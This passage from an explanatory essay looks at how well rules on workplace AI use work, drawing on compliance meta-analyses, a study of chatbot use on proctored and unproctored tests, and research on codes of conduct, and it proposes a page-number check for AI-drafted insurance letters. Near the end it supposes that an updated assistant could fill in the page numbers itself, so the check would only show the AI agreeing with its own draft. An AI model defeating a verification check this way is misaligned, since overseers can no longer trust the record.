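| Own positive attitude to complying | 0.57 |
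| Others' expectation that they comply | 0.54 |
| Top management's commitment | 0.47 |
| Usefulness of the system | 0.42 |
| Certainty of detection | 0.41 |
| Ease of using the system | 0.36 |
| Severity of punishment | 0.11 |
| Rewards | 0.05 |
| Cost of complying | −0.33 |

These figures mostly describe intentions. Twenty-one of the studies asked employees whether they planned to comply, and only five measured "actual" compliance (one did both). Even "actual" compliance was measured by whether employees agreed with statements such as "I comply with the policy". An employee who approves of a rule will usually say she intends to follow it, which may be why attitude ranks first in the table. Cram and colleagues extended their analysis to 95 papers in 2019, but more answers of this kind still wouldn't show what employees do.

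### Supervised and unsupervised tests

Records of behaviour are available for students. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 12.2 million response times from a test that more than 400 US colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students took it at a campus centre with a human proctor, and others took it remotely with nobody watching. They compared word problems, which a student can copy into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which require moving parts of a plot on the screen.

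In unproctored tests, response times on word problems fell by 11.6 per cent relative to graph problems over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release (confidence interval 6.5 to 16.3 per cent), but they did not fall in proctored tests. On a smaller set of randomly assigned questions, the odds of answering a word problem correctly, relative to graph problems, rose by 85 per cent without a proctor and fell by 25 per cent with one. Chatbots could explain the rise if students used them during unproctored tests, and the fall if students had learnt less by relying on them while studying.

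An average fall of 11.6 per cent doesn't mean that 11.6 per cent of answers came from AI. The study averages the logarithm of response time, which fell by 0.123. If a chatbot halves the time a student needs and nothing else has changed, the share of answers involving one is

0.123 / ln 2 = 0.123 / 0.693 ≈ 0.18,

or 18 per cent. If it cuts the time by three-quarters, the share is about 9 per cent.

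Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe AI use directly or assign proctors at random. Because a proctor both restricts access to AI and makes detection likely, their study can't separate the effect of restricted access from that of deterrence. It is still good evidence that the two together change behaviour, and it covers far more people than the supervised essay experiment at Middlebury.

Universal proctoring would be expensive, and the researchers think the cost would fall hardest on poorer colleges. They prefer to set more problems that chatbots can't easily answer, but acknowledge that AI able to read images and control a browser will make such problems harder to find. Employers will need to update their technical controls for the same reason.

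### An approved tool

Employees have less reason to use a public chatbot if their employer supplies an AI tool that is as good. Supplying one is a form of substitution, the second level of the hierarchy of controls, so in principle it should work better than a rule alone.

The evidence is weak and mostly indirect. In the studies that Cram and colleagues combined, employees reported more compliance when they found a system useful and easy to use, and less when complying took more effort. But the figures for usefulness and ease of use each come from only three results, none about AI. Samsung switched to approved chatbots, but without a count of leaks, we can't tell whether the switch changed employees' behaviour.

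Employees who have an approved tool may still use others. In the Melbourne survey, the share of AI users who used free public tools and the share who used tools from their employer add up to 112 per cent, so at least 12 per cent used both.

To measure the effect of providing licences, an employer could hand out the first ones by lottery and compare how often staff with and without them visit public chatbots. It should count visits per employee rather than the share of AI use that is unapproved. If staff make 100 unapproved and 100 approved uses a week, and approved use then grows to 400, the unapproved share falls from 50 to 20 per cent, although just as much data may be leaving the firm. The employer would need an anonymous survey to measure use on phones.

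CDC also advises comparing the new risks of a substitute with the old ones. A licensed assistant might end the leaks, but staff might then draft so many more letters with AI that more wrong figures could reach clients.

### Rules people can use

When a rule is specific, people know what to do and managers can see whether they have done it. The Campbell Institute's guide for employers, *Life-Saving Safety Rules* (2017), warns that a rule such as "act safely" is "impossible to enforce consistently" because it leaves too much room for interpretation. "Verify all AI output" is also too open to interpretation to enforce consistently.

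Involving the people who do the work should reveal where a rule clashes with it. HSE's *Why is good procedure design important?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends procedures that the workforce "owns" and finds useful. Hale and Borys want workers to help write the rules, but put even more weight on keeping them up to date through regular discussion between workers, supervisors and experts. Their framework is informed advice that they left for others to test. Mascini gives a reason to listen to rule-breakers too, because the explanations that workers at a coke factory gave for breaking safety rules cast doubt on the usual assumption that the rules were good and the workers wrong.

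There is little direct evidence that such rules work better. In *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, a 2008 review of research on companies' codes of conduct, Kaptein and Schwartz found no study that linked a code's effect to how the company developed the code. One experiment they cite found that differences in a code's design had no significant effect.

Cram and colleagues report "enhanced compliance" with general security policies compared with specific ones, such as rules on virus scans, but their numbers don't establish that more people comply with general policies. Cram and colleagues found that factors such as other people's expectations predict compliance more strongly when researchers ask about a general policy (0.63 against 0.20 for expectations). It is also easier for people to say they follow "the security policy" than to say they ran a scan last week.

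So the case for specific rules written with staff rests mainly on reasoning. Such rules are still an easy improvement, and a rule must be specific before anyone can measure whether people follow it.

### Training and managers' example

Training should help people who don't know a rule or lack the skill to follow it, but it rarely achieves much alone. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) reviews meta-analyses from many fields. Among interventions aimed at individuals, those that targeted knowledge had the least impact, followed by those for general skills. Similarly, training cut failures by only 2 per cent in the hospital phishing trial.

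The example managers set could matter more, because staff learn from their manager which rules the organisation takes seriously. If Maria's team leader praises her for clearing 40 letters by lunchtime, she can work out that nobody expected her to check them.

Most of the evidence on this comes from studies of codes of conduct. Of the 79 studies that Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed, 35 per cent found codes effective, 16 per cent found a weak effect, 33 per cent found no significant effect and 14 per cent had mixed results. One study found that codes could be counterproductive. Most studies asked people for their impressions, and questionnaires generally gave more favourable results than other methods.

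Only four studies used fairly objective data. In one study of 485 American manufacturers, codes had a slight but not significant effect on legal violations. In another, damage to company vehicles at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport fell by 25 per cent in the six months after the airport introduced a code. That is encouraging, but it is a before-and-after figure from one organisation.

*From Symbolic to Substantive Documents* (Kaptein, 2009) tested which features of a code matter by asking 2,390 American employees how much misconduct they had seen in the past year, whether their employer had a code, and how their managers behaved. The existence of a code accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in misconduct. How clear, accessible and useful employees found the information about the code accounted for another 11 per cent. Managers' behaviour added 13 per cent, and the behaviour of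 immediate managers was more strongly associated with misconduct than that of senior managers. The later version, *Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011), reports that the full model explains 32 per cent of the variation.

These results suggest that a document matters much less than what managers do with it, but they probably exaggerate the difference. The same employees rated their managers and the misconduct, so someone who dislikes her boss may rate both badly. Managers were also rated on whether they would never authorise unethical conduct, which is close to the outcome itself. With the other factors held constant, frequent messages about the code went with slightly more misconduct, perhaps because companies in trouble send more reminders.

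The evidence that training alone does little is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that managers' example changes behaviour is only suggestive. An employer could test the effect of example by randomly choosing some team leaders to check a few letters in front of their teams each week, then comparing how many planted errors their teams and the other teams catch.

### Reporting without blame

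An employee who reports a mistake quickly gives the firm a chance to warn the client and fix the rule. Fear of punishment discourages such reports, and reporting rates were somewhat lower in English hospitals where staff said people involved in incidents were punished.

A written promise may not be enough to change that. In an experiment that Kaptein and Schwartz describe, participants imagined that their boss had asked them to sign a report with a serious calculation error and destroy the correct figures. Telling them that the company's code granted amnesty to anyone who told the boss's superior the truth changed their decisions by only 3 per cent. Most of the crowd workers who had clearly used AI did not admit it, despite a similar promise. A survey of 613 American management accountants, *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context*, found that people at companies with codes perceived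 less wrongdoing but were no more inclined to report it.

Blame-free reporting and deterrence can support each other if the firm penalises concealment rather than mistakes. Suppose Maria would suffer 2 points of embarrassment for reporting a wrong letter and 10 for getting caught hiding one. If the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent, hiding it leads to 1 point on average, so she is better off keeping quiet. If the chance is 30 per cent, the average rises to 3 points and she is better off reporting it. Making the report less embarrassing would have a similar effect.

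This evidence is too weak to show that blame-free reporting reduces incidents. Such reporting may still be worth having, because an organisation that doesn't hear about its mistakes can't tell whether its other measures work.

### What stricter measures cost

Monitoring can damage the relationships that reporting depends on. For *To Police or to Guide*, Gu, Santo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 American computer science instructors, who said that policing AI use added to their burden and worsened their relations with students. Thirteen interviews can't show how common this is. The paper also summarises earlier research in which students were unsure what AI use they could disclose without risking a penalty. Employees who are similarly unsure have a reason to move their AI use to their own phones.

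Suppose staff paste client data into public chatbots 100 times a month on company machines, and the broker starts monitoring those machines. If 40 of those pastes stop, 40 move to phones and 20 continue, recorded pastes fall by 80 per cent but actual pastes fall by only 40 per cent, and the broker can no longer see 40 of the 60 that remain.

Bans also give up the time that AI saves. If AI saves the broker 100 hours a month but causes two wrong letters that each take 15 hours to put right, a ban that everyone obeys avoids 30 hours of corrections but loses the 100 hours. One leak of medical records could outweigh that saving, which is a reason to ban particular data from particular tools rather than to ban AI altogether.

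### Rewriting "verify all AI output"

The broker could replace "verify all AI output" with a specific task:

> Before a letter goes to a client, the handler who signs it finds every sum and date in the insurer's original document, not in a summary, and enters the page number beside each one. The system sends the letter only when every figure has a page number. Each week the compliance officer draws 20 sent letters at random, and a colleague from another team checks their figures against the originals without seeing the handler's page numbers.

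The handler who signs is now responsible for the task, and the page numbers provide a record of it. The weekly check is independent because the colleague has to find each figure again instead of approving Maria's work. The rule covers all letters, so nobody can avoid it by hiding that AI wrote one. Maria should see the draft first because she knows which originals are scans that she can't search.

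Suppose, as before, that her department sends 500 AI-drafted letters a month, 10 of them with a wrong figure, and that handlers who follow the rule catch 80 per cent of these errors. The rule then stops eight wrong letters a month, and two still go out. At two extra minutes a letter, following the rule takes about 17 hours a month, or roughly two hours for each error caught.

The weekly sample covers about 87 letters a month, so it will include one of the remaining errors only about once every three months. Clients have already read the letters by the time they are sampled, so the sample is mainly useful for showing whether the handlers' checks work. If the handlers began to type page numbers without looking, the sample would include one or two wrong letters a month, and it could take several months to distinguish this from bad luck.

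Checks tend to become routine. British surgical teams, for example, attempted the last part of their checklist in only 9 per cent of observed operations. The broker could detect this sooner by planting errors in drafts, say 10 wrong figures a month, with a safeguard to stop those letters from going out. Handlers who still caught 80 per cent on average would catch four or fewer in less than 1 per cent of months, so one such month would be a good reason to look into what had changed.

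Other failures would remain even if everyone followed the rule. A letter can have every figure right but omit the exclusion that means the client gets nothing. The insurer's original may be wrong. The vendor may update the assistant so that it fills in the page numbers itself, and the record would then show only that the AI's output is consistent with its own draft. If the broker later lets an AI agent answer clients by text message, the figures it gives them will not pass through the letter system.
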